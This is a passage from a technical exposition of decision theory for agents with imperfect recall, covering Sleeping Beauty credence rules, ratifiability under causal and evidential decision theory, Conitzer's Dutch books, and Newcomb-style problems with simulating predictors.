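Because the test is weak, some policy always passes it. An agent that can randomise always has an ex ante optimal policy, and that policy is ratifiable. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that equilibria of this kind also exist in every finite game with several players, even when no Nash equilibrium does. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing their whole policy while the others keep theirs.)

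In their example, a driver who can't tell two exits apart is fleeing a policeman. He waits either at the first exit or further along the highway, and a camera guarantees that he catches her if she takes the second exit. Whatever he does, her best reply is either always to leave or always to continue, and mixing the two is worse. But if she is certain to do either, he can wait where he will catch her, so there is no Nash equilibrium.

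If she controls only her immediate action, there is an equilibrium in which she always leaves at the first exit and he waits there and catches her every time. Continuing once wouldn't help, because she expects to leave at the next exit, where the camera is. She would escape if she continued at both. Lambert and colleagues accept that their approach can fail to rule out an unrealistic equilibrium and is less suitable for players who can control their future actions.

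### When the payoffs add up

Conitzer shows that a CDT thirder can't get stuck with a bad policy if the problem is additive. A problem is additive if the agent's actions don't affect how often it wakes or what it knows at later awakenings, and if changing the action at one awakening changes the total payoff by the same amount whatever the agent does at the others.

In an additive problem, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises ex ante expected payoff. The total payoff is a sum of contributions from each possible awakening, and the designer weights each contribution by the probability of the coin toss outcome that leads to that awakening. A thirder's credence in each awakening is proportional to the same probability, so both calculations favour the same action. The ex ante payoff is linear in each action probability, so the CDT agent's extrapolation from the slope is exact for large changes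 as well as small ones.

A CDT halfer can fail in an additive problem, as in the car example with *g* = 3 and *L* = 2. Conitzer's example uses the same stakes.

The result covers some bets that Briggs's proof left out, such as bets on the day, because it allows the payoff to depend on which awakening it is. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes she can accept a bet that wins 2 if it is Monday and loses 5 if it is Tuesday. In advance, always accepting has an expected value of ½ × 2 + ½ × (2 − 5) = −½. A thirder has credence 2/3 in Monday, so under CDT she values the bet at 4/3 − 5/3 = −1/3 and refuses it. A CDT halfer who splits her credence in tails evenly between the two days has credence 3/4 in Monday, so she values the bet at 3/2 − 5/4 = 1/4 and accepts it.

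A CDT thirder is therefore safe from Dutch books in every additive problem if she knows in advance what bets she will be offered.

Conitzer thinks the class might be somewhat wider, but warns that extending it isn't easy. For example, if an action could change what Beauty knows later, the action's value might depend on how she used that information, even if the direct payoffs were still additive. She would again need to coordinate her choices across awakenings.

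### Three Awakenings

Conitzer uses a game called Three Awakenings to show what can go wrong outside this class. There is no coin toss, and researchers wake Beauty on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, erasing her memory each time. At each awakening she presses Left or Right. Her total payment is 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, 0 if twice and 100 if three times.

Conitzer assumes that Beauty expects to make the same choice at both other awakenings. If she expects to press Left at both, pressing Right now raises her payment from 200 to 300. If she expects to press Right at both, pressing Right now raises it from 0 to 100. Right is better by 100 in either case, so a CDT agent presses it every time and gets 100, although always pressing Left would have paid 200.

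If Beauty can randomise, her other two choices may differ. Let *r* be her probability of pressing Right. The ex ante expected utility is

U = 200(1 − *r*)³ + 300 × 3*r*(1 − *r*)² + 100*r*³ = 200 + 300*r* − 1200*r*² + 800*r*³.

When Beauty wakes, both her other choices are Left with probability (1 − *r*)² and both are Right with probability *r*². In each case she gains 100 by pressing Right now. With probability 2*r*(1 − *r*) she presses Right at exactly one of the others, and pressing it now as well would reduce her payment from 300 to 0. Overall, pressing Right instead of Left is worth

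100(1 − *r*)² − 600*r*(1 − *r*) + 100*r*² = 100 − 800*r* + 800*r*².

The slope of U is 300 − 2400*r* + 2400*r*², which is three times this amount. The identity requires this factor of three because Beauty always makes three visits.

The two actions are equally good when *r* is about 0.146 or 0.854. "Always Right" is also ratifiable, because an agent that expects to press Right both other times gains 100 by pressing it now. "Always Left" is not ratifiable, because an agent that always presses Left would gain 100 by pressing Right once.

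| Chance of pressing Right | Worth in advance | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | No |
| 0.146 | 221 | Yes, and the best policy |
| 0.854 | 79 | Yes, but the worst policy |
| 1 | 100 | Yes |

So the best and worst policies are both ratifiable. An agent that expects exactly 0.854 is indifferent between the actions. If it expects slightly more, it prefers Right, which leads it towards "always Right". If it expects between 0.146 and 0.854, it prefers Left.

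"Always Right" is worth less than half as much as the best policy, but an agent that follows it can't tell this by considering a single change, because pressing Left once would lower its payment by 100. Pressing Left all three times would raise the payment to 200, whereas extrapolating from the single press would suggest a loss of 300 and a payment of −200.

It therefore matters whether the designer chooses the policy. If the designer works out the best policy and gives it to the agent, an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. If the designer supplies only CDT and GT and leaves the agent to find a policy consistent with them, the agent may settle on "always Right". Better credences wouldn't help, since halfers and thirders agree that each of the three days has probability 1/3.

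### If the agent cannot randomise

An agent that can't randomise has only two policies in Three Awakenings. "Always Left" is the better one, but only "always Right" is ratifiable. So the best available policy is no longer guaranteed to be ratifiable.

The proof of that guarantee relies on small changes to the policy. At "always Left" (*r* = 0), the slope correctly indicates that pressing Right occasionally would help. An agent that can randomise can stop when *r* reaches 0.146. Without randomisation, the agent's only other policy is "always Right", and the slope at *r* = 0 doesn't measure how good that policy is. The driver without a coin is even worse off, since neither fixed policy is ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues say that their version of CDT does not work well without randomisation even in simple settings, so they allow randomisation throughout their analysis.

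This difficulty arises only with absentmindedness. Without it, some fixed policy is always as good as any randomised one, so the best fixed policy is still ratifiable. Additive problems avoid the difficulty even with absentmindedness, because their payoffs are linear in each probability. For other problems, a designer using CDT with GT should give the agent a source of randomness that it can use again, independently, at each visit.

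### Shaw's Waking Game

Shaw (2013), in *De se belief and rational choice*, argues that standard decision theory fails in some cases of uncertainty about one's location. Conitzer discusses a game that Shaw devised, in which the thirder appears to choose wrongly and the halfer correctly. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once after heads, on Monday, or four times after tails, from Monday to Thursday. She presses Left or Right each time and receives a single payment at the end:

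| Coin | Beauty's choices | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Left | 400 |
| Heads | Right | 200 |
| Tails | Left every day | 100 |
| Tails | Right every day | 200 |
| Tails | Left on Monday, Right at least once later | 200 |
| Tails | Right on Monday, Left at least once later | 100 |

Shaw assumes that Beauty can't randomise and that she believes people in this experiment make the same choice at every awakening. Before the experiment, the expected value of always pressing Left is ½ × 400 + ½ × 100 = 250, and that of always pressing Right is 200.

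A thirder gives each of the five possible awakenings credence 1/5. Suppose she follows CDT and expects to press Left at any other awakenings. If she presses Left now, she expects ⅕ × 400 + ⅘ × 100 = 160. If she presses Right, she gets 200 after heads, 100 if it is Monday after tails, and 200 on any later day, for an expected value of 180. If she instead expects to press Right at the other awakenings, Left is worth 180 and Right is worth 200. She presses Right in either case and ends up with 200 instead of 250.

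A halfer has credence 1/2 in heads and, if she divides the rest evenly, 1/8 in each tails awakening. If she expects to press Left in her other awakenings, Left is worth 250 and Right 187.5. If she expects to press Right in them, Left is worth 262.5 and Right 200. She therefore presses Left and gets the better result.

Conitzer doesn't think this counts against thirding, because the same kind of loss occurs in Three Awakenings, where nobody disagrees about the credences. In both games, the effect of pressing Right depends on what Beauty does at other awakenings, and she can't coordinate her choices between awakenings.

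The comparison is even closer if Beauty can randomise in Shaw's game. With *r* again the probability of pressing Right, the ex ante expected utility is

300 − 150*r* − 50(1 − *r*)⁴ + 50*r*⁴,

and its slope is 50 − 600*r* + 600*r*². The best policy is to press Right with probability 0.092, which is worth about 252. A CDT thirder who expects to follow this policy has no reason to change it, although "always Right", worth 200, is ratifiable too. A CDT halfer's only ratifiable policy is "always Left", worth 250. So halving protects Beauty from the bad policy but also stops her from adopting the best one.

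Conitzer adds a coin to Three Awakenings to show that a clearly mistaken credence can also be profitable. The coin lands heads with probability 99%, in which case Beauty plays the original game. If it lands tails, she also wakes three times, but receives 100 each time she presses Left and nothing for pressing Right. She should be 99% confident of heads, because she wakes three times either way. If she can't randomise and expects her other two choices to match, Right is worth 98 more to her than Left. She therefore presses Right every time, which is worth 99 in advance.

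Now suppose Beauty has the probabilities backwards and is 99% confident of tails. She presses Left every time, for an expected payment of 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 300 = 201. Being wrong about the coin more than doubles her expected payment, but this doesn't show that her credence was correct.

The success of CDT thirders in additive problems is better evidence, since those problems involve no coordination failure. Conitzer sees it as some support for thirding but doesn't think it settles the dispute. A halfer can still insist on judging each choice from the present moment on, regardless of which plan was best in advance.

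To get around this reply, Conitzer considers a Beauty who cares only about the next few moments and receives chocolate right after each choice. If the game is additive, her other awakenings don't matter to her, so her choices should reflect her credences about where she is now. But Conitzer doubts that we could learn much more from such an example than from the original puzzle, in which she makes no choices.

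## Evidential decision theory with generalised double halving

In Three Awakenings, an agent using CDT with GT could get stuck on "always Right" because it considered changing only one press at a time. An EDT agent assumes that it presses the same button at all three awakenings, so it compares 200 for always pressing Left with 100 for always pressing Right. If it can randomise, it compares every probability of pressing Right and chooses 0.146, which gives the best policy.

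An EDT agent that uses GDH avoids this kind of trap in every decision tree where the improvement requires changes at only one information set.

### Why the two rules fit

Suppose an agent at an information set considers an action α, which may be a random mixture of the available actions. Under EDT with GDH, the expected utility of α is

EU(α) = (sum of P(*z*) × *u*(*z*) over all courses *z* that visit the set) ÷ *R*.

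Here *u*(*z*) is the payoff at the end of course *z*, P(*z*) is the probability of that course if the agent uses α throughout the set, and *R* is the reach probability.

As explained earlier, *R* doesn't depend on α, because the agent first arrives at the set before choosing anything there. The choice of α also has no effect on courses that miss the set, so they contribute a constant *K* to the ex ante expected utility. Tewolde and colleagues use these two facts in their proof, which comes down to

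ex ante expected utility = *R* × EU(α) + *K*.

The α with the highest value for the agent therefore also has the highest value for the designer. The identity for CDT with GT was accurate only for very small changes in the policy, but this equation holds for changes of any size.

For example, suppose there is a 1/4 chance that a friend takes the absentminded driver home from the bar, which is worth 4. Otherwise the driver sets off alone and continues with probability *b* at each exit. In the bar, the plan is worth

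¾ × (4*b* − 3*b*²) + ¼ × 4.

At an exit, the driver knows that the friend didn't help and values the plan at 4*b* − 3*b*². The plan *b* = 2/3 is best both in the bar, where it is worth 2, and on the road, where it is worth only 4/3.

The agent and the designer can still disagree about how much a mistake matters. In Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper, an agent takes a branch with a small probability ε and makes a choice there that lowers its payoff by 1. The agent thinks it would gain 1 by correcting the choice, but the designer's expected gain is only ε.

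The agent must calculate its GDH credences from the policy it is considering, not from its old one. Each complete course of events already includes everything the agent does, so its payoff is fixed. If the credences also stayed fixed, every α would have the same value. An EDT agent prefers one action to another only because they give it different credences about which course it is on.

### How GT counts visits twice

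GT gives a course of events with *n* visits *n* times as much weight as GDH does. An EDT agent with GT therefore values α at

(sum of *n*(*z*) × P(*z*) × *u*(*z*) over all courses) ÷ *F*,

where *F* is the visit frequency. But *u*(*z*) already includes the consequences of using α at every visit, so multiplying by *n*(*z*) counts the visits again. Dividing by *F* doesn't generally correct this, and *F* can itself change with α.

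Conitzer gives an example suggested by a reviewer. Beauty chooses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, Right pays 2 if it landed tails, and the other combinations pay nothing. In advance, always choosing Left is worth ½ × 5 = 2.5, and always choosing Right is worth ½ × (2 + 2) = 2. An EDT thirder values Left at ⅓ × 5 = 5/3 and Right at ⅔ × (2 + 2) = 8/3, so she chooses Right. The second tails awakening raises both her credence in tails and the payoff she expects after tails.

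The same error can occur when there is only one payment. In Shaw's Waking Game, Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, but the researchers pay her only at the end. If she can't randomise, an EDT thirder values always pressing Left at ⅕ × 400 + ⅘ × 100 = 160 and always pressing Right at 200. She presses Right, although Left has an expected payoff of 250 before the experiment. An EDT halfer values Left at 250 and correctly presses Left.

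If every course that reaches the set visits it the same number of times, the extra factor cancels. This is why an EDT agent can use either credence rule in Three Awakenings.

### A game with one player per information set

An EDT agent with only one information set can compare all its policies directly. With several sets, the version of EDT used here lets the agent change its action only at the set it is in and keeps the rest of the policy fixed. The agent then needs a test for ratifiability, as a CDT agent does. A policy is ratifiable under EDT with GDH if, at every information set the agent may visit, no other action, randomised or not, has a higher expected utility than the one the policy prescribes.

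By the equation above, a policy passes this test exactly when no change confined to one information set would raise the ex ante expected utility. Tewolde and colleagues interpret this as a game in which each information set has its own player, who chooses one action, possibly randomised, for the whole set. The players choose simultaneously, and each receives the agent's ex ante expected utility. The ratifiable policies are exactly the Nash equilibria of this game.

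Players with a common payoff can still fail to coordinate. In the two-choice tree from the first section, "always left" is an equilibrium, although it is worth only half as much as "always right". Going right with probability 1/3 at each choice is another equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 2/3. In both cases, the agent can do better only by changing its policy at both information sets.

The loss can be arbitrarily large. If going right twice paid a million, "always left" would still be ratifiable and still be worth 1. As Tewolde and colleagues point out, a team whose members share a goal can get stuck in the same way.

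If the agent has only one information set, the game has only one player, and the ratifiable policies are exactly the ex ante optimal ones. This applies to the absentminded driver, Three Awakenings and Shaw's game.

A single agent always has a policy that is ratifiable under EDT with GDH, because an ex ante optimal policy exists and is ratifiable. But this guarantee fails when the agent has an opponent. In the game where the driver flees the policeman, the driver has one information set, so an equilibrium based on EDT would have to be a Nash equilibrium, and the game has none.

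### How the solution concepts are ordered

In their 2022 working paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under EDT with GDH, and that every policy ratifiable under EDT with GDH is also ratifiable under CDT with GT.

No change at a single information set can improve an ex ante optimal policy, so the policy is ratifiable under EDT with GDH. Very small changes at an information set don't improve it either, so by the gradient identity the policy is also ratifiable under CDT with GT.

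Tewolde and colleagues use a small tree to show that neither of these implications works in reverse. The agent starts at an information set with three actions, L, C and R. L takes it back to the same information set, where it chooses again without knowing that it has been there before. R takes it to another information set, where it chooses X or Y. L followed by R and then X pays 5, R immediately followed by Y pays 1, and every other course pays nothing. If *l* and *r* are the probabilities of L and R, and *x* is the probability of X, the ex ante expected utility is

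5*lrx* + *r*(1 − *x*).

The best policy, worth 5 × ½ × ½ = 5/4, is to toss a fair coin between L and R and then choose X. If the agent always chose Y, it could get at most 1.

Consider an agent that expects always to choose C, and to choose X if it ever reaches the other set. This policy is worth 0, but it is ratifiable under CDT with GT. If the agent switches to L once, it returns to the same set and chooses C. If it switches to R once, it then chooses X and gets nothing. To win the 5, it would have to depart from C twice. An EDT agent considers using the coin at both visits, sees that this is worth 5/4, and rejects the original policy.

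Finally, suppose the agent always chooses R and then Y, which is worth 1. If Y is fixed, the ex ante expected utility is *r*, so R is the best choice at the first set. If R is fixed, switching to X would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. The policy is therefore ratifiable under EDT with GDH, although it is not optimal. To get 5/4, the agent would have to introduce the coin and switch to X together, but introducing the coin alone would reduce its expected payoff to 1/2.

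| Policy | Worth in advance | Ratifiable under CDT with GT? | Ratifiable under EDT with GDH? | Ex ante optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L or R by fair coin, then X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

EDT with GDH therefore excludes some bad policies that CDT with GT allows, but it doesn't solve coordination problems between information sets. A designer who wants the optimal policy still has to find it and give it to the agent.

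### Why randomised actions need their own comparison

The agent that always chooses C would also miss the improvement if it used EDT but considered only fixed actions. Always choosing L is worth 0 because the agent never gets to R, and always choosing R is worth 0 because the agent then chooses X. Always choosing C is also worth 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose between L and R is worth 5/4.

A CDT agent can ignore randomised actions when it tests a policy. It changes only its present action, so the value of a mixture is the average of the values of the actions in it, and no mixture can be better than the best fixed action.

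An EDT agent uses the mixture at every visit, and this may produce a combination of actions that no fixed action can. For example, the absentminded driver gets home by continuing once and then exiting.

For the same reason, it is harder to check whether a policy is ratifiable under EDT than under CDT. Tewolde and colleagues explain that absentmindedness can make the ex ante expected utility depend on the square or a higher power of an action's probability. To test a policy, an EDT agent has to find the highest point of a curve, or of a surface if there are more than two actions, and Tewolde and colleagues know of no simple general method for doing this. A CDT agent only has to compare a short list of actions.

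### Conitzer's Dutch book

All these results assume that an EDT agent treats its choice as evidence only about what it does at points it can't tell apart from the current one. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, drops that assumption and finds a set of bets that guarantees a loss for both halfers and thirders.

Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether her Monday room is white or black. A second fair coin, with sides marked "grey" and "opposite", determines the colour of her Tuesday room. If it lands "grey", the Tuesday room is grey. If it lands "opposite", the Tuesday room is black after a white Monday and white after a black Monday.

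Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands grey. Then, each time she wakes in a white or black room, the bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if that coin lands opposite. There is no bet in a grey room. If she accepts every bet, her results are:

| Monday room | Tuesday room | Bet before the experiment | Bets in white and black rooms | Total |
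|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | 22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | 9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | 9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | 22 | −24 | −2 |

The initial bet has an expected profit of 1, so she accepts it whichever decision theory she follows.

If she then wakes in a white room, she can rule out a black Monday followed by a grey Tuesday. The three remaining cases are equally likely, and each contains exactly one white awakening, so GT and GDH both give each case credence 1/3. The second coin landed opposite in two of the three.

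Under CDT she considers only the bet in front of her, which is worth ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2, and she refuses it. An EDT agent might reason that white and black rooms are completely symmetric, so if she accepts here she would accept in a black room too. If the coin landed opposite, she then wins 9 twice, and accepting is worth

⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4.

She accepts, and would do the same in a black room, so she loses 2 however the coins land.

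In advance, a policy of accepting the bet in both white and black rooms is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. The policy looks profitable in the white room because Beauty counts what she would win in black rooms but not what she might lose there. A black-room bet loses only when a black Monday is followed by a grey Tuesday, and seeing a white room rules that out.

Briggs's immunity result doesn't apply, because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Her black-room winnings are the same whether she accepts or refuses in a white room, and so cancel when she compares the two, unless her white-room choice is evidence about black rooms.

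Like Hitchcock's, this bookmaker could sleep and wake on Beauty's schedule and know only what she knows, including the colour of the room. Beauty could also know the whole betting plan from the start.

Her choices don't have to match perfectly either. Conitzer notes that the Dutch book still works if she is only 99% sure that she would choose the same way in the other colour. In fact, much less is enough. Suppose accepting in a white room, instead of refusing, raises her credence that she would accept in a black room by *e*. Accepting then comes out ahead by

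⅔ × 9 × (1 + *e*) − ⅓ × 24 = 6*e* − 2,

so she takes the bet whenever *e* is greater than 1/3.

The loss can occur without forgetting. Conitzer replaces the white and black awakenings with two women who think alike, share a bank account and can't communicate. One wakes whenever the original Beauty would have been in a white room, and the other whenever she would have been in a black one. If each treats her own choice as evidence about the other's, they accept the same bets and lose 2 together.

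Conitzer also has a simpler example of the same mistake, with a coin that is equally likely to land heads, tails or on its edge. Beauty wakes in one room after heads, in another after tails, and once in each if the coin lands on its edge. Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and Right pays 2 at each awakening if the coin landed on its edge. In advance, always choosing Left has an expected payoff of 2, and always choosing Right 4/3. But in either room, Beauty has credence 1/2 that the coin landed on its edge. If she expects to make the same choice in the other room, Left has an expected payoff of ½ × 3 = 3/2 and Right ½ × 4 = 2, so she chooses Right.

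### Limiting the evidence or choosing a whole policy

One reply is to let a choice count as evidence only about choices the agent makes with identical information. In a white room, Beauty would then treat her black-room choices as fixed, value the bet at −2 and refuse it. In the three-sided coin example, she would value Right at ½ × 2 = 1 and choose Left.

Conitzer finds this restriction very unappealing as an account of what Beauty should believe. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of some relevant difference. The restriction could be reasonable if, for instance, Beauty knew that separate parts of her brain made the decisions in white and black rooms. But if she knew that the colour had no influence on how she decides, it would be strange for her to learn nothing from her choice in a room of one colour about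 her choice in a room of the other.

This is a strong objection to EDT as a general theory of rational choice, but it matters less to a designer who can write the restriction into the agent's decision rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of EDT, as Tewolde and colleagues present it, includes this restriction. When the agent considers a new action, it assumes that it takes that action at every past and future visit to the present information set and keeps to its existing policy at all other sets, however similar they look. It then calculates its GDH credences from the policy with this one change. It compares randomised actions as well as fixed ones.

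Given this definition, the equation at the start of the section holds and the agent is safe from Conitzer's bets. But a designer can't get the same protection by telling an agent to choose whatever would be the best news. An agent that understands its own program will probably notice that its choices in white and black rooms are correlated. If it uses that knowledge after updating on the colour of the room, it will accept the losing bet.

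The other reply is to keep the connection between the rooms but choose a whole policy before conditioning on the colour. Accepting in both colours is worth −3, accepting in only one is worth ½ × 9 − ¼ × 24 = −1.5, and refusing in both is worth 0. The agent refuses, because the calculation includes the black-room losses that Beauty ignored. Choosing a whole policy also solves the coordination problem in the two-choice tree, where an agent limited to one information set can get stuck on "always left".

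The agent then has to follow the same policy throughout, which can be difficult if several are equally good. Halpern and Pass give an example in which a coin lands left or right and the agent sees the result. The agent can stop and take 2, or continue, forget the result and guess it, winning 3 if the guess is correct and losing 6 if it is wrong. One optimal policy is to stop after left, continue after right and guess "right". This policy is worth 2.5, and so is its mirror image.

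If the agent forgets which of these policies it chose, it can't find out by working out the best policy again, because the two are tied. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might then stop in both cases and settle for 2. The designer can avoid this loss by storing the chosen policy where the agent can always read it, or by giving the agent a fixed rule for breaking ties.

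## Predictors and near-copies

In the cases so far, one choice has settled another only where the agent couldn't tell the two decision points apart. But a predictor or an imperfect copy can respond to the agent's policy without being in the agent's position. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick first published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a highly accurate predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

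The boxes' contents are already fixed, so a CDT agent takes both boxes, which gets it $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. An EDT agent takes one box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. A designer who chooses the policy in advance also prefers taking one box, which is worth about $1,000,000, compared with about $1,000 for taking both. GT reconciled CDT with the designer's view for the absentminded driver, but it can't do so here, because there is only one decision point the agent could be at.

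### If the predictor runs a simulation

Suppose the predictor makes its prediction by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent can't tell that it is simulated. The tree now has two decision points in one information set, and an agent facing the boxes has credence 1/2 in each. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is therefore

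½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the statistician Radford Neal proposed versions of this argument in 2005 and 2006. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through it in detail and gets the same figure. Judged in advance, a policy of taking one box is better by $999,000, exactly twice that figure. Neal explains that there are two instances of the agent, and each brings about half of the gain. This is the earlier identity for CDT with GT, with a visit frequency of 2.

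Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. In advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000. They imagine that the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. This makes the predictor 75% accurate and gives the decision tree the same shape as Sleeping Beauty's, with one decision after heads and two after tails.

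A thirder therefore has credence 1/3 in being the simulation, and a halfer who splits the tails credence evenly has 1/4. Under CDT, taking one box is better than taking both by about $332,667 for the thirder and by $249,250 for the halfer. Both take one box, but only because the prize is so large. If the opaque box could hold at most $2,500, the expected value in advance would be $1,875 for taking one box and $1,625 for taking both. The thirder would still take one. The halfer would calculate the advantage of taking one box as ¼ × $2,500 − ¾ × $1,000 = −$125, and would wrongly take both.

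The same model covers any accuracy *r* above 1/2 if the predictor runs a simulation with probability 2*r* − 1 and otherwise fills the box at random. With the original prizes, a CDT thirder takes one box whenever *r* is above 0.5005, which is also the threshold for EDT.

### Replacing a response with simulated choices

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this method can go. In their setting, other parts of the world, called dependants, act with probabilities that depend on the agent's policy. A dependence function describes this link. For instance, if the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the 75% predictor fills the box with probability ¼ + *p*/2.

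An exact simulation model replaces the dependant's decision with a fixed number of simulated choices, each drawn independently from the agent's policy, and a possibly random rule for turning the results into an action. Such a model exists exactly when the dependence function can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions with no negative coefficients. The 75% predictor's function qualifies because it equals ¾*p* + ¼(1 − *p*).

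A dependant that relies on simulations of the agent can't act with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*). It would have to act for certain when *p* is 1/2 and never when *p* is 0. But an agent that tosses a fair coin will sometimes refuse in all of the simulations, and the dependant then can't distinguish it from an agent that always refuses.

When an exact model exists, one can apply CDT with GT to the new tree, and the ex ante optimal policies are ratifiable, as before. A problem may have many exact models, since one can always add a simulation and ignore its result. All of a problem's exact models have the same ratifiable policies.

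### The twins

The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason in very similar ways. Theodora takes a sleeping drug and chooses twice, forgetting the first choice before she makes the second. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea chooses once. She gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates.

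Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora is the more indecisive twin. Even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora does so only five times in six.

For an exact model, suppose Theodora simulates Dorothea three times at each awakening. The probability that at least two of the three simulations cooperate is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If Theodora does what the majority did with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6, she cooperates with probability 1/6 + ⅔(3*p*² − 2*p*³), which is F(*p*). The tree then contains six simulated choices and one real one, so under GT Dorothea has credence 1/7 in being herself.

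If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2, whatever Theodora does. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In that case, cooperating raises the probability that Theodora cooperates at that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. Dorothea gains 3 from this, but only if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability F(*p*). Overall, cooperating instead of defecting is worth

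6/7 × 3 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × ⅔ × F(*p*) − 1/7 × 2 = (24*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*) − 2)/7.

Her ex ante expected utility is 2(1 − *p*) + 3F(*p*)², and its slope is seven times this value, once for each decision point.

| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Worth in advance | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes, but the worst policy |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes, and the best policy |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

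So the simulation model makes the best policy ratifiable, but it doesn't rule out the others. If Dorothea expects to defect every time, she also expects the other two simulations to defect. One vote for cooperation would change nothing, so she has no reason to cast it.

The same trap costs much more in a version of Newcomb's problem from Neal, in which the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. The best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983. This is worth eight cents more than always taking one box, because the agent occasionally gets the extra $1,000 and the majority of the simulations still almost always takes one box. Neal shows that this policy is stable under small changes. But "always take both" is also ratifiable, and it is worth only $1,000. An agent that expects to follow it has credence 1/4 that it is real, in which case taking one box would lose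 it $1,000, and credence 3/4 that it is a simulation, in which case the other two would outvote it.

### Approximate and local models

In a second version of the twins example, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she aims to cooperate with probability *p*, she actually cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. She expects Theodora to cooperate at both awakenings with this same overall probability, so Theodora's probability of cooperating at each awakening is √(0.1 + 0.8*p*). Dorothea's ex ante expected utility is 2.1 + 0.8*p*, so she should aim to cooperate every time. No exact simulation model exists, because √(0.1 + 0.8*p*) isn't a polynomial in *p*.

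An approximate model uses a large number of simulations, and the dependant applies the dependence function to the fraction of them that cooperate. If the function is continuous, the approximation becomes arbitrarily close as the number of simulations grows, and some sequence of ratifiable policies in these models approaches the ex ante optimal ones. In the twins' case, "always cooperate" is the only ratifiable policy once the number is large enough. The general result is weaker than it sounds, because adding small ripples to the approximations can create flat points almost anywhere, and so make a bad policy the limit of ratifiable ones too.

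A local model needs only a few simulations. It has to match the dependence function only at the policy the agent expects to follow and for tiny changes around that policy. This is enough for CDT, which evaluates changes to only one action at a time. If the agent expected to follow a different policy, it would use a different model. Local models exist exactly when the dependence function is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere.

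### Generalised Generalised Thirding

Cooper and colleagues also give a credence rule that leaves out the simulations, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT). For each dependant, one chooses a weight ρ and, for each action *a*, a substitute policy τ(*a*). They have to describe how the dependant responds to small changes. If the agent's policy moves a small fraction ε of the way towards always taking *a*, then the dependant's policy must move a fraction ρε of the way towards τ(*a*). In symbols, where π is the agent's policy and F(π) the dependant's,

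F(π + ε(*a* − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ(τ(*a*) − F(π)),

with an error that shrinks faster than ε. The agent's credence that it is at decision point *s* is

(ρ × expected visits to *s*) ÷ (the sum of ρ × expected visits over all decision points),

using at each point the weight of the dependant that acts there. When the agent considers taking *a*, it supposes that the dependant at its current point would follow τ(*a*). For an exact copy, ρ can be 1 and τ(*a*) can be *a* itself, so if every dependant is an exact copy, GGT reduces to GT.

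In the second twins example, one can give Dorothea's medicated self a weight of 1 and Theodora a weight of 2. Dorothea decides once and Theodora twice, so Dorothea's credence in being herself is 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 1/5. If she is herself, choosing to cooperate makes cooperation 0.8 more likely and costs 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If she is at one of Theodora's awakenings, it raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. On balance, cooperating is worth ⅘ × 0.6 − ⅕ × 1.6 = 0.16 more than defecting, so she cooperates. (Cooper and colleagues use a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea and get a credence of 1/6. That weight doesn't satisfy their definition, but the error cancels out when she compares the two actions.)

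They prove that if the dependence functions are differentiable, a policy is ratifiable under CDT with GGT exactly when it passes the earlier slope test, in which the rate of gain from shifting towards any single action is zero or negative. So every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable, but some bad ones can be too. If a problem has an exact or local simulation model, setting each weight to the number of simulations gives the same beliefs as that model. The result also holds for an agent with several possible observations if the agent applies the rule to each one separately.

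### Problems that no self-locating belief can fix

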